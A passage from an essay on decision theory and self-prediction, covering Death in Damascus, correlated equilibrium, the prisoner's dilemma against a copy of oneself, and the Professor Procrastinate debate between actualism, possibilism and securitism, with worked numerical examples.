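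Huttegger supposes that the two probabilities approach each other. Khan thinks they most plausibly move at the same speed, since you have no reason to trust one more than the other. Then u rises as fast as v falls, so their sum stays constant. They meet at 0.5, where staying is worth 5 and going is worth 4, so you end up certain that you will stay. If the book is instead right about 99% of those who stay but only 85% of those who go, the sum is 0.86, the probabilities meet at 0.43, and you end up certain that you will go. In both cases the starting probabilities determine where deliberation ends.

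In Newcomb's problem the starting values don't matter. The evidential comparison depends on the difference between the two probabilities, not their sum, and the difference always shrinks to zero as they converge.

Khan examined whether the evidential traveller could reach the causal equilibrium through deliberation, and found that this would require a coincidence. The two probabilities would have to approach each other at unequal speeds and meet at exactly 0.45 just when the traveller's act credence was also at its equilibrium value. The only alternative is for the two probabilities to sum to 0.9 and the act credence to be at equilibrium from the start, so deliberation would achieve nothing. Khan concludes that the metatickle approach has so far failed to reconcile the two theories.

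The proof covers problems with two options and two states, and the equal speeds are a reasonable assumption. The convergence is also doubtful, for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem. Someone who believes the book is right 99% of the time, even about people who have thought as hard as she has, can't also believe that her choice is no evidence of where Death will be.

### Time to think, and the right to an x

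The agent in Death in Damascus has limited time to deliberate, because Death is coming tomorrow. In *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, Pacuit presents Skyrms's principle that nobody can decide on an act that isn't an equilibrium of her deliberation, but adds that this holds if we ignore the time and other resources that processing takes. Armendt takes these limits into account more fully. Huttegger reports that Armendt allows a rational agent to stop deliberating before she has all the information if expense or some other constraint requires it.

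With the figures above, a traveller who begins at 0.20 and has time for only four steps stops at 0.42, when Aleppo is ahead by about 0.6. If she would lose more than that by thinking for another round, it seems sensible to leave for Aleppo. If she begins at 0.80 instead, she finds Damascus ahead after four steps and stays. So what a hurried agent does depends on where she starts. But if she knows that she started at 0.20 and always stops after four steps, she can work out at the beginning that she will go to Aleppo. That is evidence that the appointment is there, so she has to start again.

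All of this relies on x, an act credence. Huttegger notes the dispute over whether agents can have such credences while deliberating, but sets it aside. Levi would not let a theory of choice use them, so it matters how much of the problem remains without x.

Much of the analysis doesn't need x, your credence that you will go to Aleppo. Levi allows conditional credences, such as how likely the appointment is to be in Aleppo if you go there. These are enough to show that neither city is ratifiable and to support the evidential theorist's conclusion that you should stay in Damascus. The equilibrium does require x. You can't avoid x by talking only about where Death will be, because Hájek's formula derives x from your credence about that. If you trust the book to be right 99% of the time, a credence of 0.45 that the appointment is in Aleppo gives an act credence of about 0.449.

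Damascus is therefore a harder case for the no-use version of Levi's thesis than the card game or the choice between two drinks. A causal decision theorist who refuses to use x has nothing to put into the calculation. Still, x matters here only as evidence of somebody else's prediction, as your record of folding did at the card table. The thought "I shall probably go to Aleppo" gives you a reason to stay in Damascus only because Death may have known it too. If you were sure that the city in Death's book had been chosen at random, you could stay without asking how likely you were to leave.

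## A prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself

The keeper of Death's appointment book has predicted what you will do, but you don't need to know what he wants or what he thinks you expect of him. In most games, each player has to predict the other. In a card game, your opponent has to guess how often you will call, and you have to guess what she has guessed in order to predict how often she will bluff. Game theorists have a method for this, but it runs into trouble when the other player reasons exactly as you do, because you can't finish predicting her until you have decided what to do yourself.

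### Predicting someone who is predicting you

The method starts with the other player's aims, written as payoffs, and her beliefs, including how likely she thinks each of your actions is. It assumes that she will take the action with the highest expected payoff. But her beliefs about you depend on what she thinks you believe about her, and so on without end. Game theorists usually avoid this regress by looking for a Nash equilibrium, as Kuhn did for his card game.

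It is less clear why anyone should expect such an equilibrium. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) pointed out that each of you would play your part only if you expected the other to do the same. He thought many people would find this circular, "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling". Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey had concluded in 1982 that decision theory cannot be used to work out what players will expect of each other, and that one should ask psychologists instead. Aumann objected that they had forgotten that a rational player considers how the others reason about him.

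Equilibria that involve probabilities are harder still to interpret. In Kuhn's solution, the second player calls with a queen one time in three. On the traditional reading, she follows a mixed strategy, using a random device to choose. Aumann found it hard to believe that serious people settle important decisions by tossing coins. The toss doesn't help the person who makes it, since in equilibrium the options she mixes are equally good for her. She mixes them only to keep others from taking advantage. In 1973 John Harsanyi showed that players don't need the coin if each player's payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next in ways only she can see. She then has a single best action every time, but her play looks random to everyone else.

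Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, also drop the varying payoffs. Each player chooses an action without randomizing, and the "one time in three" is the other player's credence about that action, which Aumann and Brandenburger call a conjecture. In matching pennies, for example, two people each show a coin, and one of them wins if the sides match. You know which side you are going to show. Your opponent assigns a probability of 1/2 to your showing each side, and you know that he does.

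"Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium" proves that if each of two players knows both sets of payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's conjecture about what they will do, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Colin thinks that Rowena might take some action. He knows her payoffs and what she expects of him, and he knows that she will do whatever is best for her given that expectation. So that action must be a best reply to her conjecture. The same holds for every action that either player thinks the other might take, and that is all an equilibrium requires. With three or more players, the theorem needs stronger conditions, even if any two of them agree about what a third will do.

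This reading fits the card game well, where your opponent predicted the probability that you would call and you chose it. But the equilibrium then describes what the players expect of each other and doesn't settle what either will do, since every action with a positive probability is equally good. The formal model is also awkward because a player's "type" in Aumann and Brandenburger's framework includes the action she takes, and she assigns probability 1 to being the type she is. She is therefore certain of her choice, which she can't be while she is still deciding, under even the mildest version of Levi's thesis.

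### A state of the world that includes your choice

The awkward feature goes back to Aumann's 1987 model, in which a state of the world specifies everything that any player might be uncertain about, including what every player does. Savage had kept acts out of his states. In Aumann's model, each player has information that rules out some of the states, and all players start from the same probabilities (the common prior assumption). A player always knows her own action, and she is rational if no other action has a higher expected payoff, given her information.

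His version of the game of chicken shows how this works. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The first number in each cell is your payoff.

| | He swerves | He drives on |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| You drive on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose there are three equally likely states, one for each outcome except the crash. In a state where you swerve, he is equally likely to swerve or drive on, so swerving is worth 4 on average and driving on would be worth 3.5. In the state where you drive on, you know he swerves, so driving on gets you 7 instead of 6. The same is true for him, so you are both rational in every state. You each average 5, compared with about 4.67 in the equilibrium where you both choose independently at random. This pattern is a correlated equilibrium, and Aumann proved that if every player is rational in every state, the players'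 actions always form one.

Including your own act in the description of each state leaves half of Savage's table empty. Aumann avoids this problem by keeping your probabilities for the other driver's action fixed and changing only your own action. This calculation gives the figure of 3.5, which takes the crash into account even though no state in the model contains one.

A state can specify your action without forcing you to take it. Aumann explained that the model is written from the point of view of an outside observer, who doesn't know what you will choose and so treats your choice as one more unknown. You need this point of view too, to work out what the other driver expects from you. He lacks your information, so you have to consider states that you already know are not the actual one.

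A second puzzle is how your own choice can be evidence about what the other driver will do. Before you learn anything, the chance that he swerves is 2/3, but in the states where you swerve it is only 1/2. Aumann replied that you are conditioning on the information that led to your choice, such as a roadside light signalling you to swerve, and not on the choice itself. This is the tickle defence in another setting, since once you have seen the light, swerving gives you no further evidence about him. The answer works for a light that you have both agreed to follow, but it helps less when the link between two players is the way they think.

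The outside observer is a good defence of the model as a description of how players look to each other, but it is incomplete as an account of deliberation, because the observer doesn't have to choose. Gilboa (1993), in *Can Free Choice Be Known?*, reached this difficulty through the argument that identical, rational players should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever one thinks of the argument, he wrote, it points to a possible inconsistency in the usual formal treatment of knowledge and decision, and theorists should take care not to assume that a player knows her own choice. He applied this warning only to the moment of choosing. You may be quite sure that you won't decide to jump out of the window tomorrow, because he would treat tomorrow's decision as one made by a different agent.

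In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bonanno favours models that follow Gilboa's advice. These models separate what a player believes, before choosing, would follow from each option from what she then does. She can therefore hold the same beliefs in two states but choose well in one and badly in the other. This seems closer to how we ordinarily criticise a decision, by asking what someone knew beforehand and whether she acted sensibly on it.

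Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, disputes Aumann's conclusion, arguing that rational players need not end up in a correlated equilibrium. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, examines the common prior, on which the result depends. Aumann gave an example without a common prior, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, yet both can expect to win 3 because they have different views of how their choices are correlated. He took this as a reason to keep the assumption, though the example could equally describe two people who have agreed to a bet.

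### The dilemma with a copy

In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by informing on them. The table below shows your payoffs, and the other player's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

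Defecting gets you 2 more than cooperating if she cooperates and 1 more if she defects. She can reason the same way, and if you both do, you each get 1, when you could each have had 3 by cooperating.

Now suppose that someone has copied you overnight and put the copy in a room just like yours. Each of you cares only about your own score, and neither can send a message. Let r be the probability that the copy does whatever you do. The evidential values are

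cooperating: 3r + 0 × (1 − r) = 3r

defecting: 1 × r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r

Evidential reasoning therefore favours cooperating when r is above 5/7, or about 0.71. With a perfect copy, you should expect 3 if you cooperate and 1 if you defect.

Let c be your credence that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3c and defecting is worth 5c + (1 − c), so defecting is better by 1 + c. That is positive whatever c is, so the causal theorist concludes that you should defect at every value of r.

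Your act credence changes the size of the advantage of defecting, but not its sign. If you think you will cooperate with probability x, then c = rx + (1 − r)(1 − x). With r at 0.9, raising x from 0.1 to 0.9 raises c from 0.18 to 0.82, and the advantage of defecting grows from 1.18 to 1.82. So the more confident you are that you will cooperate, the more a causal theorist thinks you would gain by defecting. In the smoking case the gap between the options stayed the same, and in Damascus it changed sign.

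With a perfect copy, c equals x. You usually predict another player's choice by working out what his aims and beliefs will lead him to do. The copy's aims and beliefs are yours, so predicting his choice this way means solving your own decision problem. Anyone who denies that you have a credence about your own choice must also deny that you have one about the copy's.

David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. Suppose each player may take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves her thousand alone. Taking the thousand is then the same as taking both boxes, and the other player's choice serves as the prediction. Nobody needs to have made a forecast in advance, as long as her choice could have served as one. With these prizes, evidential theory favours cooperating when r is above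 0.5005, as in Newcomb's problem. The threshold is higher in the points game because the gain from defecting is larger relative to the gain from the other player's cooperation. Defecting adds 1 or 2 points to your score, and her cooperation adds 3 or 4.

Lewis thought you should take the thousand no matter how similar you and the other player are. He also argued that Newcomb's problem, which many people had dismissed as a fantasy about impossible predictors, is as common as the prisoner's dilemma.

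### Four ways to reach cooperation

Evidential theory gives one argument for cooperating with a copy. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave another in the 1980s, which he called superrationality. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) presents it as a procedure for symmetric games, in which both players face the same payoff table.

1. Assume that there is exactly one rational strategy.
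2. Since the players' positions are the same, it must be the same strategy for both, so the result lies on the diagonal of the table.
3. Choose the strategy that gives the best result on the diagonal.

On the diagonal of the dilemma's payoff table, where both players make the same choice, each gets 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so both cooperate. The procedure also requires each player to know that both are superrational, to know that the other knows this, and so on.

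The weak point is the third step. A causal theorist can accept the first two, since on her view the only rational strategy for either player is to defect, and mutual defection is also on the diagonal. But getting from "we shall do the same" to "so I should do what would be best if we both did it" requires treating your own choice as settling which diagonal cell you are in, and she denies that you may do this. The procedure also needs a change for some payoffs. In a version that Aumann uses, joint cooperation pays 2, joint defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 6. If each player independently cooperates with probability 2/3, they average about 2.33, which is more than either outcome on the diagonal pays.

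The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends the step that the causal theorist rejects. He imagines that you are a computer program and that your copy runs on identical inputs far away. Whatever you write on the whiteboard in your room also appears on his. If someone offered you ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, you would fail, whatever you tried. Carlsmith concludes that you control what the copy writes and, in the same sense, whether he cooperates. He doesn't think that you cause the copy's actions or change the past. But in a deterministic world you also can't make the future different from what it was always going to be, and people still say that they control what they do tomorrow.

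He also objects to the expected values that causal theory uses. Suppose you and your copy can each either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand, and you begin 99% sure that the copy will take the thousand. Causal theory then values sending the million at $10,000, which is 1% of a million. But you know that if you send the million, you will receive a million, so it is odd to base your choice on an average that you would never expect to get.

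Functional decision theory, which the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), leads to the same choice through the calculation that the two players share. Two pocket calculators that multiply the same numbers show the same answer because they do the same calculation, though neither affects the other. Similarly, a decision procedure gives the same result for a given problem, whoever follows it. Yudkowsky and Soares ask which result would be best, given that every copy of the procedure will produce it, and against a twin the answer is cooperation.

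Yudkowsky and Soares's theory differs from evidential theory when a correlation has a source other than a shared decision procedure. A gene that causes both smoking and cancer isn't running your decision procedure, so they would tell you to smoke. This distinction seems right, but it requires an account of what would be true if a fixed procedure gave a different result from the one it gives. That is like asking what would follow if seven times eight were 54, and they admit that they don't have a general answer.

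### Correlation is not control

The causal theorist replies that none of this gives you any power over the copy. Bonanno quotes William Harper, who wrote in 1988 that causal independence is part of the idealisation built into games of this kind, and Robert Stalnaker, who wrote in 1996 that one player's choice cannot influence the beliefs or actions of the others. Bonanno turns the idea into a condition on beliefs. When you suppose that you act differently, you must not change which actions you think the other player might take. This condition is implicit in Aumann's definition of a rational choice, and the 3.5 in the game of chicken depended on it.

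On this view, the outcome in which you defect and the copy cooperates still counts as a possible result of defecting, even if you are certain that the copy will match you. If you both cooperate, you could have had 5 by defecting. Carlsmith thinks this comparison is empty, because no effort of yours could ever produce that result. The causal theorist can answer that if the world is deterministic, the past rules out every option except the one you take, even when you choose lunch alone. You still have to compare the options, and you do so by imagining a small difference in yourself. In the dilemma, the causal theorist imagines that difference in your room and leaves the copy's room as it is.

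Bonanno doubts that the condition is a requirement of rationality. A third player may rationally expect two others to act alike without thinking that either influences the other. In Aumann's example, the two went to the same business school, and the third player doesn't know what it teaches. Bonanno sees no reason why one of the two can't believe the same about himself and his former classmate. Wolfgang Spohn once found it absurd to assign probabilities to one's own acts, but he has since developed an equilibrium concept that allows the players' acts to be correlated. Joint cooperation in the dilemma satisfies it. Spohn says the players need only believe that their actions have a common cause, not that there is a causal loop.

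The business-school case shows only that you can reasonably believe "if I cooperate, she probably will too", a conditional credence that even Levi would allow. The third player is just predicting the other two, like the insurer in the smoking case, and a causal theorist can let you hold the belief while denying that it is a reason to cooperate. Bonanno's argument therefore shows that the cooperator's belief can be rational, but not that it should guide her choice. One-boxers and two-boxers disagreed about that same question, and playing against a copy doesn't settle it, although it makes defecting seem much stranger than taking a second box.

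Hammond (2008) takes a position between the two sides. He describes people as thinking "quasi-magically" when they act as if their own behaviour affected the disposition of others, without believing in any causal link. He regards this as folly by the standards of ordinary game theory, but argues that it can sustain cooperation in a large group of identical players and so leave them all better off.

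Bonanno describes a computer that receives your choice as input and then makes the same one. Everybody should cooperate with this opponent, and a causal theorist who knows how it works will do so because her choice causes the computer's. If the computer instead runs a perfect copy of her reasoning and never sees her choice, she will defect, even though either machine allows only the same two results, mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

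### How alike two players have to be

The views differ on how similar the other player must be to you. Hofstadter's procedure requires her to be superrational and to know that you are too. Functional decision theory requires only that she follow the same procedure as you on this problem. Carlsmith's whiteboard example requires an exact copy, though he thinks a weaker correlation still gives you a reason to cooperate. It probably won't matter if the copy wears a different hat, but it may matter if a light in your room signals that the copy has already chosen, because the copy saw no such light and seeing it may change how you think.

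In evidential theory, whether you should cooperate depends on how much more likely the other player is to cooperate if you do than if you don't. It is easy to use the overall rate at which players match instead, but that rate can be high even when their choices are unrelated. Suppose that 90% of people defect, and that each decides independently. Two of them picked at random will match 82% of the time (0.81 for two defectors and 0.01 for two cooperators), which is well above 5/7. Yet cooperating with such people has an expected payoff of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, while defecting has one of 5 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.4. They match often because most people defect, and your choice is no evidence about theirs.

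A simple model separates the two. Let s be the chance that the other player's reasoning runs parallel to yours, so that she will do whatever you do. Otherwise she cooperates with probability k regardless of what you do. Then

cooperating: 3s + 3k(1 − s)

defecting: s + (1 + 4k)(1 − s)

In the points game, cooperating has the higher evidential value when s is greater than (1 + k)/(3 + k). This threshold is 1/3 if the players who don't resemble you never cooperate, 3/7 if half of them do, and 1/2 if they all do. So you would need to think there was more than a one-in-three chance that a stranger was effectively your twin in this decision.

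Few strangers come close to being copies of each other. In 1983 Hofstadter tried the dilemma on twenty of his friends, using the payoffs above in dollars. Each person made a single choice, which counted against all nineteen others. He had chosen them for their cleverness, and many were professionally good at reasoning. They all received the same letter and had plenty of time to think. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15, but if all twenty had cooperated, each would have earned $57. The split suggests that when two people both reason well, this is poor evidence that they will make the same choice.

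The answer depends on the stakes. With Lewis's prizes, s only has to exceed one in a thousand, and an evidential theorist might think it does for almost anyone who seems to approach problems as she does. But the tickle defence applies here too. If she already knows that she is trusting, and thinks that people who share her background usually are, she may learn very little more about the other player from her own decision to cooperate.

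## The professor who expects to procrastinate

You can't be entirely sure that you will carry out your plans next month, just as you can't be sure that a stranger will reason as you do. You will still have your memories and most of your aims, but by then you may be tired or tempted by something else. If a choice today turns out well only if you make a second good choice later, you need some idea of what that second choice will be.

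Philosophers usually discuss this through the case of Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor invites to write a review. He is the best person for the job and has the time, but he puts things off. If he accepts, he will probably never write the review, leaving the editor with nothing. If he declines, someone less qualified will write an adequate one. Holly Smith published the original version of the case in 1978, under the name Holly Goldman, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took it up in 1986.

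Say that accepting and writing is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting and not writing is worth 0. If p is the chance that he will write the review once he has accepted, then

value of accepting = 10p

value of declining = 6

Accepting is better only if p is above 0.6. If he has written three of the ten reviews he accepted in the past, he can estimate p at 0.3. Accepting is then worth 3, so he should decline.

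If the editor had asked him about a colleague with the same record, he would have told her to try someone else. May he use his own record in the same way? Doubts about assigning credences to a choice you are making now don't rule this out, because writing the review is a later choice, and even Levi allowed people to predict their later choices. But the professor can do nothing about his colleague's habits, whereas he could simply write his own review, and if he fails to, that will be his own doing.

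### What he would do and what he could do

Actualists say that the professor should plan on what he would in fact do, while possibilists say that he should plan on what he could do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), both sides usually assume that there is a fact about how he would act. Suppose he certainly wouldn't write the review. For an actualist, accepting leads to 0 and declining leads to 6, so he ought to decline. For a possibilist, the professor ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts he can perform over the rest of his life. That series includes accepting and then writing, so on this view he ought to accept.

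Both sides can agree that the professor can accept the review and, once he has accepted, can write it. In a narrower sense of "can", however, a person can do something later only if wanting now to do it would lead them to do it. If the professor will put off the review however keen he is today, he can write it in the first sense but not in the second. Smith began with the first sense and later preferred the second, arguing that people can make no practical use of advice to do something that none of their present desires would lead them to do.

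Possibilism can imply that someone should take the first step towards a disaster. *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, by Cohen and Timmerman, gives the example of Alice, whose former partner has invited her to his wedding. Going and staying sober is worth 20, going and getting drunk is worth −20, and staying at home to do research is worth 15. By an expected-value calculation, she should accept only if the chance that she will stay sober is above 0.875. Possibilism implies that she should accept even if she is certain to get drunk and ruin the day, and even if a life were at stake.

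Possibilists reply that the professor has two obligations of different kinds. He ought unconditionally to accept and stay sober, but given that he won't stay sober, he ought to decline. They treat advice similarly. Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, you should tell him to turn left, although he ought to turn right. So a friend may rightly tell the professor to decline even though he ought to accept. This is a reasonable account of the friend's advice, but the professor also has to advise himself, and he can't do that by telling himself something he believes is false. He can send only one reply, and if he should act on the conditional obligation, the possibilist has accepted the actualist's practical advice.

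Actualism has the opposite fault, because it lets people escape obligations by having bad characters. It excuses an unreliable professor from a review that a conscientious one ought to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a much worse case. A murderer could kill nobody today or tomorrow, but if he kills nobody today, he will in fact kill ten people tomorrow. If he kills one person today, he will stop there. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today. A bystander who could influence only today's killing might face a terrible dilemma, but the murderer can also kill nobody on either day, and only his own will stands in the way.

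Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, hold that the professor ought to accept and write when the options are complete plans, but ought to decline when the options are the replies he can send today. He can't do both, but they argue that he can still avoid violating an obligation. If he accepted and wrote, it would be false that accepting leads to no review, so he would never have had an obligation to decline. Their view lets us criticize him for not accepting and writing while still advising him to decline. But it requires giving up the principle that if you ought to do two things together, you ought to do each of them, and it leaves some doubt about which "ought" should guide his reply.

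Another of Smith's cases shows that actualists need to limit which of your acts you may take as given. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck, and changing lanes there is illegal. If she changes lanes, she will disrupt the traffic, and she will disrupt it more if she doesn't accelerate. Suppose she will in fact change lanes, and won't accelerate whichever lane she is in. Since she is going to change lanes, it seems she should accelerate. Since she isn't going to accelerate, it seems she should stay in her lane. But if she accelerates and stays in her lane, she will hit the truck.

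Each piece of advice holds fixed something that Jones is deciding at that moment. A third view, securitism, avoids this by basing its advice on what you can secure now. In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman call a course of action securable if you can form an intention now that would lead you to carry it out. Jones can secure staying in her lane at her present speed, so she should do that. The professor should accept if a sincere resolution today would get the review written, even if he would otherwise procrastinate. If he would put it off whatever he resolved today, he should decline.

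Securitism seems to draw the line in a good place. The less the professor's intentions today control what he does later, the more his later conduct resembles a colleague's, and the stronger the case for predicting it from his record. But securitism still implies that the murderer should kill someone if no intention he could form today would restrain him tomorrow.

### Today's self and Friday's self

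One economic model treats a person's later self as a different decision-maker. Robert Strotz set out the main idea in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). People give less weight to a cost or benefit the further off it is. If the weight falls by the same percentage for every day of delay, their ranking of two future results stays the same as the dates approach. If it falls in some other way, they may change their minds even though they have learned nothing new.

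Suppose the professor divides every cost and benefit by one plus the number of days until it arrives, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. Writing the review will cost him 2 in tedium on a Friday and bring him 4 in satisfaction the following Monday. (These figures are separate from the 10, 6 and 0 above.) When Friday is D days away, writing is worth

4/(4 + D) − 2/(1 + D)

A month ahead, with D at 30, this is about +0.05, so he wants to write. On the Wednesday before, it is zero. On Friday it is 1 − 2 = −1, and he goes for a walk instead. If he instead took 10% off for each day of delay, Monday's 4 would be worth about 2.9 on Friday, which is more than 2, and he would want to write at every stage.

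Strotz described several ways to live with such reversals. Someone who doesn't notice them will keep making plans and abandoning them, but someone who does can reason backwards, as in a game, to choose the best plan she will actually follow. The professor predicts that he won't write on Friday, so he declines today, as an actualist would advise. The model treats his later act as another agent's choice, much as Gilboa treated tomorrow's decision as somebody else's. This probably goes too far, because a promise the professor makes to the editor today would still bind him on Friday, whereas it wouldn't bind a colleague.

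The remaining strategy is precommitment, which means changing your later options or incentives in advance. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He expects the song to make him want to go to them, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

The professor can do something similar by giving a friend some money to keep if he misses the deadline. On Friday, writing falls short of being worthwhile by 1, so in the model he would write if not writing meant losing more than 1 that day. If, more realistically, a forfeit of F raises his chance of writing from 0.3 to 0.9, then with the original figures accepting is worth 9 − 0.1F, which is better than declining as long as F is below 30.

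Possibilists have trouble explaining why anyone should take such precautions. In Timmerman and Swenson's example, Apathetic Andy could give to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, but he will give only if he reads Singer. Possibilism permits him to play video games, because doing so is part of one of the best series of acts he could perform.

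Props and routines may also explain why preference reversals do less damage than the model suggests. Heath and Anderson (2009), in *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, observe that everyone procrastinates sometimes, but only 15–20% of adults call themselves chronic procrastinators or find that procrastination interferes with their major goals. They think philosophers exaggerate the threat by looking for willpower only inside the head.

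Ulysses is in one respect an easier case than the professor. If nobody who hears the Sirens' song can resist it, his response isn't up to him, and he may predict it as he would a storm. Nothing similarly irresistible keeps the professor from working.

### Evidence of difficulty

White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, introduces what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith with the example of a friend who inherits some money. You ask what he will do with it, and he says he will probably gamble it away. You tell him he would do better to save it. He agrees, but says you have missed his point, because he is only telling you what anyone who knows him would predict. The friend is failing to take responsibility for his actions by treating his own choice as something to speculate about.

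Berislav Marušić thinks the professor makes the same mistake if he uses his record to forecast whether he will write. In a 2015 book, Marušić called the mistake epistemic evasion. You commit it if something is up to you and you settle whether you will do it by looking at the evidence, when you should look at the reasons for and against doing it.

However, he doesn't want you to ignore the evidence. Marušić and Schwenkler's *Agency and Evidence* explains how to use it with the example of a marathon that assigns places by lottery. You have an 80% chance of getting a place. If you get one and no injury or emergency stops you, there is an 80% chance that you will run. Although the odds are the same, you can sensibly make your decision to run depend only on whether you get a place, since making it depend on whether you will run would amount to deciding to run if you run.

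Marušić and Schwenkler argue that if you decide to run only if you still feel like it, you have only decided to start training and see how it goes. On the day, you might stay at home because of a sprained ankle or a strong desire to stay in bed. They say that only the ankle would give you a reason to stay at home, so it belongs among the conditions of your decision, whereas the desire is something to overcome.

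So you should take the 20% chance of dropping out as a sign that running a marathon is hard, and ask whether it is worth that much effort. If it is, you look for ways to succeed, such as joining a training group or spending the week before the race watching films about runners. Likewise, the professor should ask whether the review is worth the effort for someone who finds writing so difficult, rather than multiply 10 by 0.3. If he thinks it is, he should clear his diary, start early, perhaps arrange the forfeit, and then give the editor a sincere promise.

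Marušić and Schwenkler object that someone who does multiply ends up with an incoherent view of the future, such as "I will run the marathon, though there is a 20% chance that I won't." Like Velleman, they hold that you can conclude that you will run without the evidence a forecast would need. You may still not know that you will run, just as someone who has done a long sum correctly, but often makes mistakes in such sums, doesn't know the answer. They accept this because if you could decide only on what you knew you would do, a very good reason to do something very hard would make no difference to your decision.

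This convincingly describes how to prepare for a race, but it probably still relies on forecasts. One premise in their model of good reasoning is that you will be much better able to finish if you join a training group, and it is hard to see what that means if joining doesn't raise your chance of finishing. You would also need some idea of how much the group helps before paying for a personal trainer as well.

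A further problem is that much of the harm falls on the editor if the professor fails. The 0.3 is the kind of information she needs to decide whether to ask someone else. If he has taken every precaution and his chance of success is still only 0.4, it seems unfair to her if he promises anyway and treats the 0.6 chance of failure purely as a reason to try harder.

### Pierre and the secret

White defends self-prediction but puts a limit on it. In his main example, the best thing you could do on Mother's Day is ring your mother and be kind to her. The worst is to ring and say something cruel, which is how these conversations usually go. Sending an email falls in between. Although nothing forces you to be cruel, White thinks you should probably not ring.

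Marušić would call this evasion. White replies that you can make this forecast and still accept that you will choose your words and be responsible for them. Your forecast is only that you can't settle the matter by deciding now, because you expect to forget your good resolution when she asks about your love life. This reply answers the charge of evasion, and it fits the securitist's idea that your later conduct counts as given when no present intention controls it.

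A cruder way to misuse a forecast is to treat your present unwillingness to do something as a reason not to do it. David Enoch points out that if someone tells you to save a drowning child, "but I'm not gonna" is barely intelligible as a reply. White agrees, and distinguishes what you are unwilling to do now from what you would be unwilling to do later. Being unwilling to jump in is no reason to stay on the bank, but expecting to be cruel on the telephone can be a reason not to dial. Even a poor forecast of what you will do later doesn't always decide the matter. Suppose a man who has committed a serious crime stands outside a police station, knowing that if he goes in he will probably walk out again without confessing. Confessing may matter so much that he should go in anyway.

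This all agrees with the calculation that compared 10p with 6. But White thinks that such calculations permit too much, and he gives Pierre as a counterexample. A friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly let it out eventually, so he decides to tell it now, while it will impress some popular people. Suppose that keeping the secret for good is worth 10, telling it now is worth 1, and telling it later for no gain is worth 0. If he has a 5% chance of keeping it, staying silent is worth 0.5, so telling it now has the higher expected value. But Pierre is using his weakness as an excuse, not managing it as you did when you sent the email.

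White thinks Pierre would be wrong to tell the secret even to cheer someone up, so selfishness doesn't explain the difference. Pierre's case differs because his loyalty to his friend already outweighed the pleasure of telling, and expecting to be disloyal later gives him no new reason to tell. White therefore proposes an anti-opportunism constraint, under which a reason can support the second-best course only if acting on that reason wouldn't conflict with the best course. Your email meets the constraint because you send it to spare your mother's feelings, which a kind call would also do. Pierre violates it because he wants to impress people with the secret, which he can't do while keeping it. If he feared blurting the secret out later in company where it would do more harm, he could tell it now to protect his friend's reputation, because silence would also protect that reputation.

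White's constraint can change the professor's answer. Suppose the 6 for declining consists of 4 for the adequate review the editor will get from someone else and 2 for a carefree weekend. He would have to give up the weekend to write the review, so under the constraint it can't count in favour of declining. If we simply drop the 2, he should accept when p is above 0.4. At p = 0.5, he should therefore accept under the constraint, although he should decline on the plain calculation. At 0.3, he should decline either way.

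White acknowledges a drawback of the constraint. If Pierre really is going to betray his friend, it would be better for him to get something out of it than nothing, but the constraint doesn't allow him to act on that. The constraint also has no effect if all reasons come from a single value, such as total happiness, because it applies only when reasons of different kinds can conflict. White finds single-value theories implausible.

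The constraint also misses some suspicious uses of a forecast. Patty is giving up smoking and has nearly a full packet left. She expects to relapse, so she keeps the packet to save $10. The constraint allows this because saving money doesn't conflict with giving up, but having cigarettes in the house will make her more likely to smoke. White calls throwing them away an agency-supporting act, one that improves your chances of doing as you should. An ordinary calculation may be enough to show that Patty is wrong to keep the packet. If giving up is worth $10,000 to her, throwing the packet away pays for itself if it raises her chance of success by at least a tenth of a percentage point.

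White isn't sure whether a further rule is needed, but he leans towards thinking that someone with a difficult aim should first find the plan most likely to succeed and only then consider what they would lose by failing. The professor's forfeit is also an agency-supporting act. On this view, the professor should give the risk of losing the forfeit less weight than the term 0.1F gives it.

### Forecasts of doing the right thing

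The professor, Pierre and Patty all expect to do something they shouldn't. In *Prediction And Decision*, a talk to the Aristotelian Society, Hieronymi (2026) turns to what she calls the happy cases, in which you predict that you will do what you have strong reason to do. She hopes they will help show what has gone wrong in the unhappy ones.

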